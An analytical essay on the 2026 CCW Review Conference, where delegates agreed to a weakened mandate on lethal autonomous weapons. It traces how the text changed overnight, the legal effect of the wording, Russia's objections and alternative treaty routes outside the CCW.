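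Accounts conflict on where Britain, France and Germany stood. The Guardian, in its report on the outcome, listed all three, with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among countries that resisted a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement. This is plausible for Britain, which had not joined the Irish-led statement in October, but less so for France and Germany, which had. The same report also described European and NATO states as supporting, or willing to accept, a new protocol.

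France and Germany may have changed their position during the week, or they may have been ready to accept a voluntary text if a protocol proved impossible. The second explanation would fit their 2017 proposal for a non-binding political declaration. Bot Mutiny's summaries are the only source here for both of the conflicting claims. The October statement is probably the better guide to what the two governments wanted, because they put their names to it.

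### How many states wanted negotiations

Supporters of a treaty cited several totals in the months before the decision, and each measured something different.

| Count | Who was counted | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70, August 2026 | All states, of which 66 were CCW parties | Negotiating on the basis of the GGE's elements |
| 130, October 2026 | All states | A new treaty on autonomous weapons |
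| 50, 22 October 2026 | States joining the Irish-led statement | A strict mandate to negotiate binding rules |
| 163, 29 October 2026 | UN members voting in the First Committee | A call for the CCW to negotiate "an instrument" |
| 98, during the conference | States whose positions campaigners had recorded | Negotiating a binding instrument, or openness to it |

The figure of 163 is the largest and the most official. The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, votes by majority. Every UN member can take part, and its resolutions do not bind the CCW. Five countries voted against the resolution and nine abstained. Roughly 67 UN members are outside the CCW, so even if all of them voted in favour, about 95 CCW parties must have done so too.

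But the resolution did not mention a protocol. In it, states asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", which a government could support while hoping for a voluntary text. The vote therefore shows very broad support for negotiating, but it is weaker evidence of support for a treaty.

The vote also showed who was likely to oppose negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. All but North Korea are parties to the CCW, so any one of the other four could block consensus on negotiations in November.

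The Stop Killer Robots count of 98, which includes states merely open to negotiations, is closer to the decision the conference faced because it concerns a binding instrument. The figure of about 100 supporters in news reports may come from the same count or from the reporters' own sources. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) gave an even narrower count of over 70 states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate from the GGE's text.

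The figure of 130 comes from a database kept by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm. It includes states that are outside the CCW and so could not have joined or blocked the decision in November.

By each of these measures except the 50-state statement, more than half of the CCW's 128 parties probably supported negotiations of some kind. A majority would have been enough in the First Committee, but under the CCW's practice a single objection blocked negotiations.

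### The text from Thursday to Saturday

Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, the same outcome and end date as in Schialer's draft. On Wednesday, Brazil's delegate told the conference that the weapons were already in use and that states were "late in developing these norms and rules".

The table follows Løvold's account, except for the time of adoption, which comes from the Guardian via Bot Mutiny. The last column lists the states he or Thöni connects with each change.

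| Time | Main wording | Legal effect | Who reportedly sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | None settled, as every operative part was in square brackets | The United States and Russia were "chipping away" at the text; no author named for each alternative |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Binding in form, but mostly a restatement of existing law | Not named |
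| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol" | Binding in form | Treaty supporters, to win over Russia and the United States |
| Around midnight | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A protocol becomes the default, not a fixed outcome | Treaty supporters, for the same reason |
| Before 2:00 | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No default form, though some of the content would be binding | Treaty supporters, for the same reason |
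| About 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No promise of binding content; bans and limits still required | Not named |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate"; "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears | No mandate to negotiate and no required content | Russia; Thöni mentions "some countries" |
| Shortly before 5:00 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The parties adopt the mandate | All parties consent |

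On Thursday, the alternative to "negotiate" was the language of the GGE's old mandate from 2023, which was to "further consider and formulate" a set of elements (United Nations, 2025). If delegates had chosen those words and an undefined "instrument or instruments", they would have come close to renewing what the group had been doing for three years.

Delegates also disagreed that evening about what a new text would do. A heavily qualified sentence in the draft suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Codifying a rule means writing down an obligation that states already have. This can make the obligation easier to apply, especially to a new technology, but it forbids nothing that was previously lawful. The wording suited governments that believed humanitarian law was already sufficient. Governments that wanted a ban on certain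 autonomous weapons cared most about the power to add rules, which the draft treated as an exception.

The "framework protocol" that appeared on Friday afternoon kept this approach. It would "specify" and "codify" the applicable law, set out measures to strengthen its implementation and develop further rules "where appropriate". Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. Elsewhere, a framework treaty states general principles and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. The CCW is already such a treaty, so a framework protocol might have required another agreement before it limited any weapon. Removing the word "framework" made the mandate clearer, so it is hard to see why Løvold counts that among the concessions to Russia and the United States.

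Reuters saw a draft on Friday with similar wording about developing further rules, but described it as a non-binding deal under which states would not immediately consider binding rules. That description does not fit a text built around a protocol, which binds the states that accept it. Reuters may have seen a different version, or its reporter and Løvold may have read the same one differently.

The talks were due to end at six that evening. Russia had repeatedly taken the floor that day to raise objections and propose small amendments. As the deadline approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni. One diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven states behind the treaty plan, urged compromise, saying "we cannot leave the table with empty hands".

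According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, several countries outside the convention were excluded from the negotiations, which led to a protest on the final day in which Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. Egypt signed the CCW but never ratified it, so it could not block a decision. It had told the First Committee in October that negotiations should finish "within a fixed, determined timeframe".

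During the night, treaty supporters gave up the binding form in stages. A mixture of binding and non-binding provisions would not by itself have been a large loss. Protocol V has a voluntary technical annex of recommended practices, and the rest of it is binding on its parties. The "presumption of a protocol" would also have required opponents to justify any other form. Once delegates removed it, the two sides would have had to argue about the form from the beginning, though the text still promised that some of the result would be binding.

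By 2:00 the draft had dropped even that promise. Løvold notes that it was "no longer, at that point, a mandate to negotiate a new treaty". Treaty supporters had therefore lost the guarantee of a binding outcome about an hour and a half before they lost the word "negotiate".

The 2:00 draft was also very close to the First Committee's resolution, since both referred to negotiations on an instrument without specifying a protocol. Russia refused to accept roughly what 163 states had supported three weeks earlier. It reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", though that phrase comes almost word for word from the official title of the CCW, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons.

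### What the choice of words changes in law

Under a mandate to negotiate a protocol, delegations bargain over the text of a treaty, and the group has not finished its task until it has a text to offer. The mandate would not oblige any state to accept the protocol, but a delegation that rejected every binding rule would be working against the group's stated purpose.

If the mandate is to negotiate an instrument, delegations still bargain over a text, but the result could be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The 2002 mandate on explosive remnants of war was of this kind and led to Protocol V, so a mandate that doesn't use the word "protocol" can still lead to a treaty.

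To elaborate an instrument is to work it out in detail, and the result can be a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty. That committee was told to produce a convention, whereas the GGE has been told to produce "an instrument", which leaves the question of legal form as it was in the 2:00 draft.

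The change from "protocol" to "instrument" therefore mattered more legally than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". When delegates work by consensus, they will do much the same drafting and bargaining under either verb. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" also had a more concrete effect than dropping "negotiate", because a text containing only principles and good practices could now fulfil the mandate.

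A government might nevertheless have legal reasons to avoid "negotiate". In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave its opinion that the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, includes bringing those negotiations to a conclusion. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a CCW mandate, which is a conference decision and not a treaty obligation. But supporters of a new treaty could have cited the word "negotiate" each time Russia argued that no new rules were needed.

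### Russia's part and that of others

Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States for blocking legal rules, but he opens the article by attributing the failure to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". The evidence supports distinguishing between the two countries. Both opposed a binding outcome, Løvold holds both responsible for weakening the text up to Thursday, and the treaty supporters made their concessions on Friday night to satisfy both. But for the final changes, between 2:00 and 3:30, he names only Russia.

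Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian made a similar distinction, accusing Russia of filibustering and acting in bad faith but saying that American delegates had been looking for a statement everyone could accept. The diplomats were anonymous, and Bot Mutiny found no Russian response in the Guardian's report. Thöni referred to "some countries", so others may also have objected to "negotiate" and let Russia do most of the talking. The United States, Israel and Belarus had voted against the First Committee's call for negotiations, so any of them might have refused the word if Russia had accepted it.

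The United States remained reluctant to accept a treaty, though it said that President Trump and President Xi of China had that same week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. According to the Guardian, China was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to have one.

The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept "negotiations". According to Løvold, delegates in the hallways saw this as part of a two-level game, a political science term for bargaining with foreign governments and one's own at the same time. A negotiator whose government allows little room for compromise can use that limit as leverage, because the other side must either concede or go without a deal. The other side usually cannot check whether the limit is real.

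The claim fits Russia's behaviour over "negotiate", which it rejected whether the object was a protocol or just an instrument. It doesn't explain the objection to "prohibitions and restrictions", which concerned the content of the text, not the kind of talks. Russia presumably either had instructions on that too or was using the late hour to ask for more. Løvold's evidence is second-hand, and the limit would have affected the other delegations in the same way whether it was real or pretended.

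### What the parties adopted

The GGE is to draft an instrument over 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties to the CCW then decide. The GGE works by consensus, so any party can block a recommendation for a protocol. If the recommendation is adopted, any party can still block the protocol itself at the later meeting. A state that wants a voluntary text faces the same obstacle, but it has less to lose from deadlock because without a new agreement it carries on under existing law.

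The group will meet for ten working days in 2027, on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September. The 2023 mandate also gave it ten days a year. The seven states had asked for 25 days in 2027 and Schialer for 15. The parties can presumably set the 2028 dates at their annual meeting in November 2027. If they allow ten days again, delegates will have 20 days to produce a finished instrument, whereas Schialer thought a draft protocol needed 30.

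The 2028 end point is firmer than campaigners had feared. Løvold predicted in October that Russia and the United States would seek a mandate built on voluntary measures, a veto for each state and no firm completion date. They secured the veto and avoided a commitment to binding rules, but did not get a commitment to voluntary ones. They did less well on the date, especially the United States, which proposed five years and got two. A deadline in a CCW mandate limits how long the group may work without a new decision, but it does not ensure that delegates will agree by then.

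### An achievement or two more years of talk

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News, but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, given that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Switzerland's foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" and noted that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that "at least it remains a possibility".

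This view has some merit. The 2023 mandate covered elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and, for the first time, requires the GGE to give its opinion on legal form. Protocol V shows that an open CCW mandate can lead to binding law, and the alternative in the early hours of Saturday was probably no mandate.

Thöni went further, telling AFP that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states can regulate. The mandate does not prevent the GGE from doing this. The words "prohibitions and restrictions" would have required something similar, but the parties had removed them to get Russia's consent.

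Critics thought the mandate was weaker than what came before. Stop Killer Robots said it "fails to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

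The Red Cross's criticism is the hardest to dispute, because the parties considered such a mandate and did not adopt it. Tegmark's goes too far if taken literally, since states agreed to write an instrument and not only to talk. His count of years is fair, though, as the CCW first met on the subject in 2014 and the new work begins in 2027. Docherty is also right that treaties can be negotiated within 15 months, but her experience includes the cluster munitions treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW and without Russia or the United States.

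Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that did not name a protocol as its goal, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The adopted mandate did not meet this condition. Any state that wanted a treaty could have blocked it as easily as Russia had blocked "negotiate", but none did. These states evidently preferred two more years in the CCW to leaving the GGE without instructions.

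Whether they were right depends mostly on Russia and the United States. The mandate allows the GGE to recommend a protocol by the end of 2028, but both governments would have to accept what they refused in November 2026. Neither gave any sign during the week that it expected to change its position.

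## Ways to make rules when one state withholds consent

States that want rules on autonomous weapons can try to change how the CCW works or negotiate elsewhere. Reforms might prevent another blocked opening but would leave Russia free to block a mandate to negotiate. A forum outside the CCW would avoid both obstacles, though Russia could then ignore the result.

| Route | Who starts it | How it decides | Likely to stay out | Effect of a Russian objection |
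|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on CCW procedure | The president or a party | Majority on procedure, consensus on the rest | Nobody | Meetings open on time, but Russia can still block a mandate |
| Standing CCW agreement on observers | The president or a group of parties | Consensus | Nobody | Russia can block the agreement itself |
| Informal CCW meetings | The chair | Consensus, once there is a text to adopt | Nobody | Talks continue, but Russia can block the result |
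| Treaty talks among willing states | A host government | Two-thirds vote if agreement fails | Russia, the United States, Israel and probably others | None, unless Russia joins and finds enough allies |
| Talks mandated by the UN General Assembly | Any group of UN members | Majority vote, unless the mandate requires consensus | The same states, though some may attend | Other states can outvote Russia |

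### Voting on procedure inside the CCW

The 2006 text of the CCW's rules does not forbid a vote on the agenda, but holding one would go against practice. The president would have to ask for a show of hands and declare the agenda adopted over Russia's objection.

Presidents of the UN climate convention, which also works by consensus, have overruled objecting states without a vote. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president declared a package of decisions adopted although Bolivia objected. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president overruled Russia in the same way. Both sets of decisions stood. But at the next session, in Bonn in June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine demanded a new agenda item on how the parties take decisions, and one of the convention's two standing committees spent the whole two-week session without an agenda. A CCW president who overruled Russia could expect similar retaliation.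 Some of Russia's critics might not support the president either. The United States defended observers in November 2026, but it relies on the same consensus practice to block a binding protocol.

Under the cluster munitions treaty's rules, as published by UNODA, a simple majority of the parties decides questions of procedure and two-thirds decide questions of substance. If delegates disagree about which kind a question is, the president rules, and a majority can overturn the ruling. This would address Ebo and Prizeman's concern about telling the two apart. With such a rule in the CCW, the president could have classed Russia's demand on observers as procedural, and a majority would have decided any appeal. But the CCW's parties would need Russia's consent to adopt the rule.

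### A standing agreement on observers

The parties could instead settle permanently what observers may do. The president of the next meeting could begin consultations on this without waiting for a formal session.

The cluster munitions rules are a possible model too. They name the organisations that may attend, including the Red Cross and the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign group. They bar observers from taking part in decisions, speaking on procedural motions, raising points of order or appealing against the president's rulings. They do not make observers speak last, and the only limit on what observers can say is that the president may call any speaker to order for irrelevance.

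Russia would want more than that. The September 2026 arrangement, under which observers spoke on every item after the parties, is a more realistic starting point because Russia has already tolerated it once. If the CCW's parties made it permanent, the EU would lose its early place in the debate, but every observer would be guaranteed a chance to speak.

The harder problem is Russia's ban on "politicised" statements. The EU's members are unlikely to accept a ban that any party can enforce, and Russia would gain little from one that lets the conference president decide which statements are politicised. An agreement is possible only if Russia cares more about when the EU speaks than about what it says, but Russia has complained mostly about what the EU says.

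### Continuing informally

Informal meetings need the least agreement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that the November talks went ahead informally to get around Russia's veto. This avoided Russia's veto over the agenda but not its veto over the outcome, which it used on the last night.

The GGE could spend all of 2027 and 2028 drafting in this way. It would need a formal decision only to adopt its report. The main drawback would be reduced openness, as it was in November. States that want a treaty might accept this for a while, but they would still have no way to proceed if a state refused to agree to the text.

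### Treaties that willing states wrote for themselves

Twice before, governments disappointed by the CCW have written a treaty outside it.

The first was on anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their mine protocol but still allowed the weapons, provided that most of them could be detected and either self-destructed or lay in marked and guarded areas. That October, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa of states that favoured a ban. At its close the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew. The remaining delegations adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 states signed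 it in December.

The second was on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2006, about two dozen states wanted a mandate to negotiate, but the parties agreed only to more discussion. On the last day, Norway announced that it would host its own talks. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted one in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

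The *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) for the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, held in Dublin, set out how the organisers meant to handle opponents. Only states that had subscribed to a declaration made in Wellington that February, which stated the treaty's aim, could participate fully. Other states could attend as observers if the Irish government invited them. Participants were to seek general agreement, but if that failed, two-thirds of those voting could adopt the treaty. Twenty-five states made a quorum.

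Under such rules, a state like Russia could either endorse a treaty's aim and get one vote among many or stay outside the decision. If it attended without endorsing the aim, it would be an observer. Neither the Dublin conference nor the Oslo conference needed to vote on its treaty. But delegates bargain differently when they know they can be outvoted, because holding out until the last night no longer guarantees a concession.

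A new process could begin quickly if a government offered to host it and pay for the first meeting. The seven states that proposed a protocol in October 2026 are obvious candidates. Austria drafted the mine treaty, and Ireland hosted the conference that adopted the cluster munitions treaty. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway belonged to the small group that led the cluster munitions talks.

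### Who would stay away

Stop Killer Robots, whose director is quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), says that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. More states than that could skip the talks or leave without signing. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules at the conference, Stanciuc reports. By this account, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a protocol. If so, it is uncertain whether either would join the talks, although both had signed the Irish-led call for binding rules in October.

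Some of these governments might change their minds. Japan would not endorse the Oslo commitment in February 2007, but it joined the cluster munitions treaty in 2009. Britain fought to keep one of its cluster weapons until the last days of the Dublin conference, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave it up. The treaty made it easier for American allies to join because it lets members carry out joint operations with non-members. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably need a similar clause for NATO members to accept it.

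A country that backs a treaty in principle may also reconsider once the text covers weapons it makes. Brazil is one of the seven states behind the 2026 proposal and has been among the most active, but it had an industry that made cluster munitions and has never joined the treaty banning them.

### Negotiations under the General Assembly

Any group of UN members can propose a General Assembly resolution that sets up negotiations and their rules. The Assembly decides by a majority of those voting, or by two-thirds on important questions, and no state has a veto. A 2011 resolution also lets EU representatives speak early, among representatives of major groups, so Russia could not easily reopen the argument over observers.

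A single state can still block talks held under the General Assembly, because members may choose to require consensus. They did so for the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions on international sales of conventional arms. A month-long conference in July 2012 ended without agreement after the United States asked for more time and Russia supported the request. At a second conference, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later, on 2 April, by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India were among the 23 states that abstained.

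The General Assembly has also adopted a treaty that a single state had blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia brought the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India, ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. An autonomous weapons treaty would have to avoid such a list, because any state on it could keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify.

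In 2017, members of the UN General Assembly negotiated the treaty banning nuclear weapons under ordinary voting rules, without requiring consensus. They adopted it by 122 votes to 1, less than four months after the first session. Every state with nuclear weapons boycotted the negotiations.

The Assembly has so far gone no further than consultations on autonomous weapons. A resolution of December 2024, which passed by 166 votes to 3 with Russia voting against, led to two days of informal talks in New York in May 2025. The 163 votes of October 2026 were for negotiations in the CCW, so it is unclear how many states would vote to move the talks. Some governments may have been comfortable supporting negotiations there because they knew Russia or the United States could stop them. But the margin was so wide that a proposal to move the talks could lose dozens of those supporters and still pass.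 The First Committee normally considers disarmament resolutions only in the autumn, but the Assembly can vote on one in plenary at other times, as it did on the Arms Trade Treaty.

If Russia blocked a protocol in 2028, the protocol's supporters could also try to take the GGE's draft to the Assembly. The Assembly could not add a protocol to the CCW, but it could adopt the same text as a separate treaty. This would work only if the GGE had produced a draft worth adopting. The texts that states took there in 1996 and 2013 were complete and had the support of most major powers, whereas the GGE's text will need Russian and American consent at every stage.

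### Who joined the earlier treaties

| Treaty | Adopted | Final decision | Parties in early 2026 | Major military powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | 18 September 1997 | No vote needed | 161 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Cluster munitions | 30 May 2008 | No vote needed | Just over 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
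| Arms trade | 2 April 2013 | 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | Over 110 | United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel |

China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted for it and signed it in September 2013, but the Senate never approved it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would not become a party. The United States had years of influence over the text because the talks required consensus, but this did not secure its membership.

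### The argument over leaving

Two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, argued for negotiating outside the CCW. In a radio interview that Løvold reported, she said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States agreed to any legal restrictions in the CCW. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" like the ones that produced the mine and cluster munitions treaties.

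On the day the conference ended, Løvold also concluded that states serious about binding rules must pursue them elsewhere. He argued, correctly, that the new mandate gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move towards such rules. He also quoted Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, who said the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that some former military officials think states should be ready to consider a new process.

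Supporters of a treaty had first sought one through the CCW. In a joint statement in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. Ministers at a New York forum in September 2026 called for talks to begin at the Review Conference. Many governments wanted Russia and the United States to take part, and they accepted a weak text in November to keep both countries involved.

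The main argument against an outside treaty, and their reason for staying, is that it would bind only the states that joined it. If Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out, some of the leading developers of autonomous weapons would have no new obligations, and the treaty might leave its members at a disadvantage against them. This matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for mines, an old technology that many armies thought they could do without. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc, which suggests that it expects to depend on these weapons much more in future.

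Russia and the United States could stay out of a CCW protocol just as they could stay out of a treaty negotiated elsewhere, so their possible absence is a weaker argument for staying in the CCW than it looks. Negotiating in the CCW adds the chance that they would help write rules they could accept. That chance looks small for the next two years, given what both governments said and did in 2026.

States may also not have to leave the CCW to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Herlofson spoke of a parallel process, and nothing in the November mandate stops a state from attending the GGE in March and a treaty conference in April. The cluster munitions talks suggest that the two forums can affect each other. In November 2006 the CCW's parties agreed only to discuss the weapons. A year later, with the Oslo talks under way, they agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on them, and Russia accepted the word "negotiate",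 which it rejected in 2026.

Those CCW negotiations lasted four years and ended without agreement. In November 2011 the United States and other states with large stocks backed a draft protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, many of them parties to the Dublin treaty, objected because they thought the protocol would legitimize newer ones. Competition from outside got the CCW to negotiate, but it also gave the treaty's supporters a stricter standard to defend. The same could happen in 2028 if the GGE produced voluntary guidelines.

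### Whether a treaty can influence states that never join

Supporters of outside treaties reply that a ban can change behaviour beyond its members. It can make a weapon disreputable, discourage banks from financing it and manufacturers from making it, and lead allies of the states that keep it to refuse to host it or help use it.

There is some evidence that a weapons treaty can influence countries that have not joined it. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but in 2014 President Obama limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula and said he hoped eventually to join. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate and a lack of orders. The number of countries producing anti-personnel mines has fallen from about 50 to around a dozen since the 1990s, though most of those that stopped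 have joined the treaty.

It is unclear how much of this the treaties caused. The United States banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the mine treaty. Its later restraint was also easy to reverse. President Trump lifted the limits on mines in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022. Biden then began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines there in 2024.

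Russia's conduct gives the sceptics stronger evidence. It has used cluster munitions and mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and neither treaty appears to have restrained it. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025 and then, along with Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, left the mine treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia. The treaties seem to have worked best on governments that cared about their reputation and had no pressing need for the weapon. A government that expects to fight Russia may decide that it needs autonomous weapons for as long as Russia has them.

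Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise. Investigators can identify a mine or a cluster bomb from its remains, but the wreck of a drone may not reveal whether a person or its software chose the target, and a software update can turn a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. A treaty could partly deal with this by requiring members to record how each attack was authorised, but non-members would have no such duty.

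Modern weapons depend on parts, software and money from many countries. A treaty negotiated outside the convention could forbid its members to supply any of these for banned systems, which might slow a non-member's production even if its government ignored the ban. The effect would depend on which suppliers joined, and would be weaker if Japan and South Korea, two major electronics producers that are reportedly reluctant to join, stayed out.

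### Moves since 21 November

The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published within hours of the conference's end, quotes Max Tegmark urging frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He could have meant the General Assembly or a conference of willing states, and he did not propose a host or a date.

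Mirjana Spoljaric, the Red Cross president, raised the subject at the UN Security Council three days later. ICRC (2026) published her speech under a title calling for no weapon to put fighting "beyond the limits of human control". The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but a single state can still block new rules there, since Russia and the United States each have a veto.

ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Red Cross's law and policy blog on 3 December, calls for a treaty to include a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had asked for the same ban before the conference. The ban would follow the 1997 mine treaty, which prohibited mines designed to be set off by a person but not those aimed at vehicles. A narrow ban might attract governments that want to keep autonomous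 defences against missiles and drones. The GGE could propose one under its new mandate, but only if Russia and the United States agreed.
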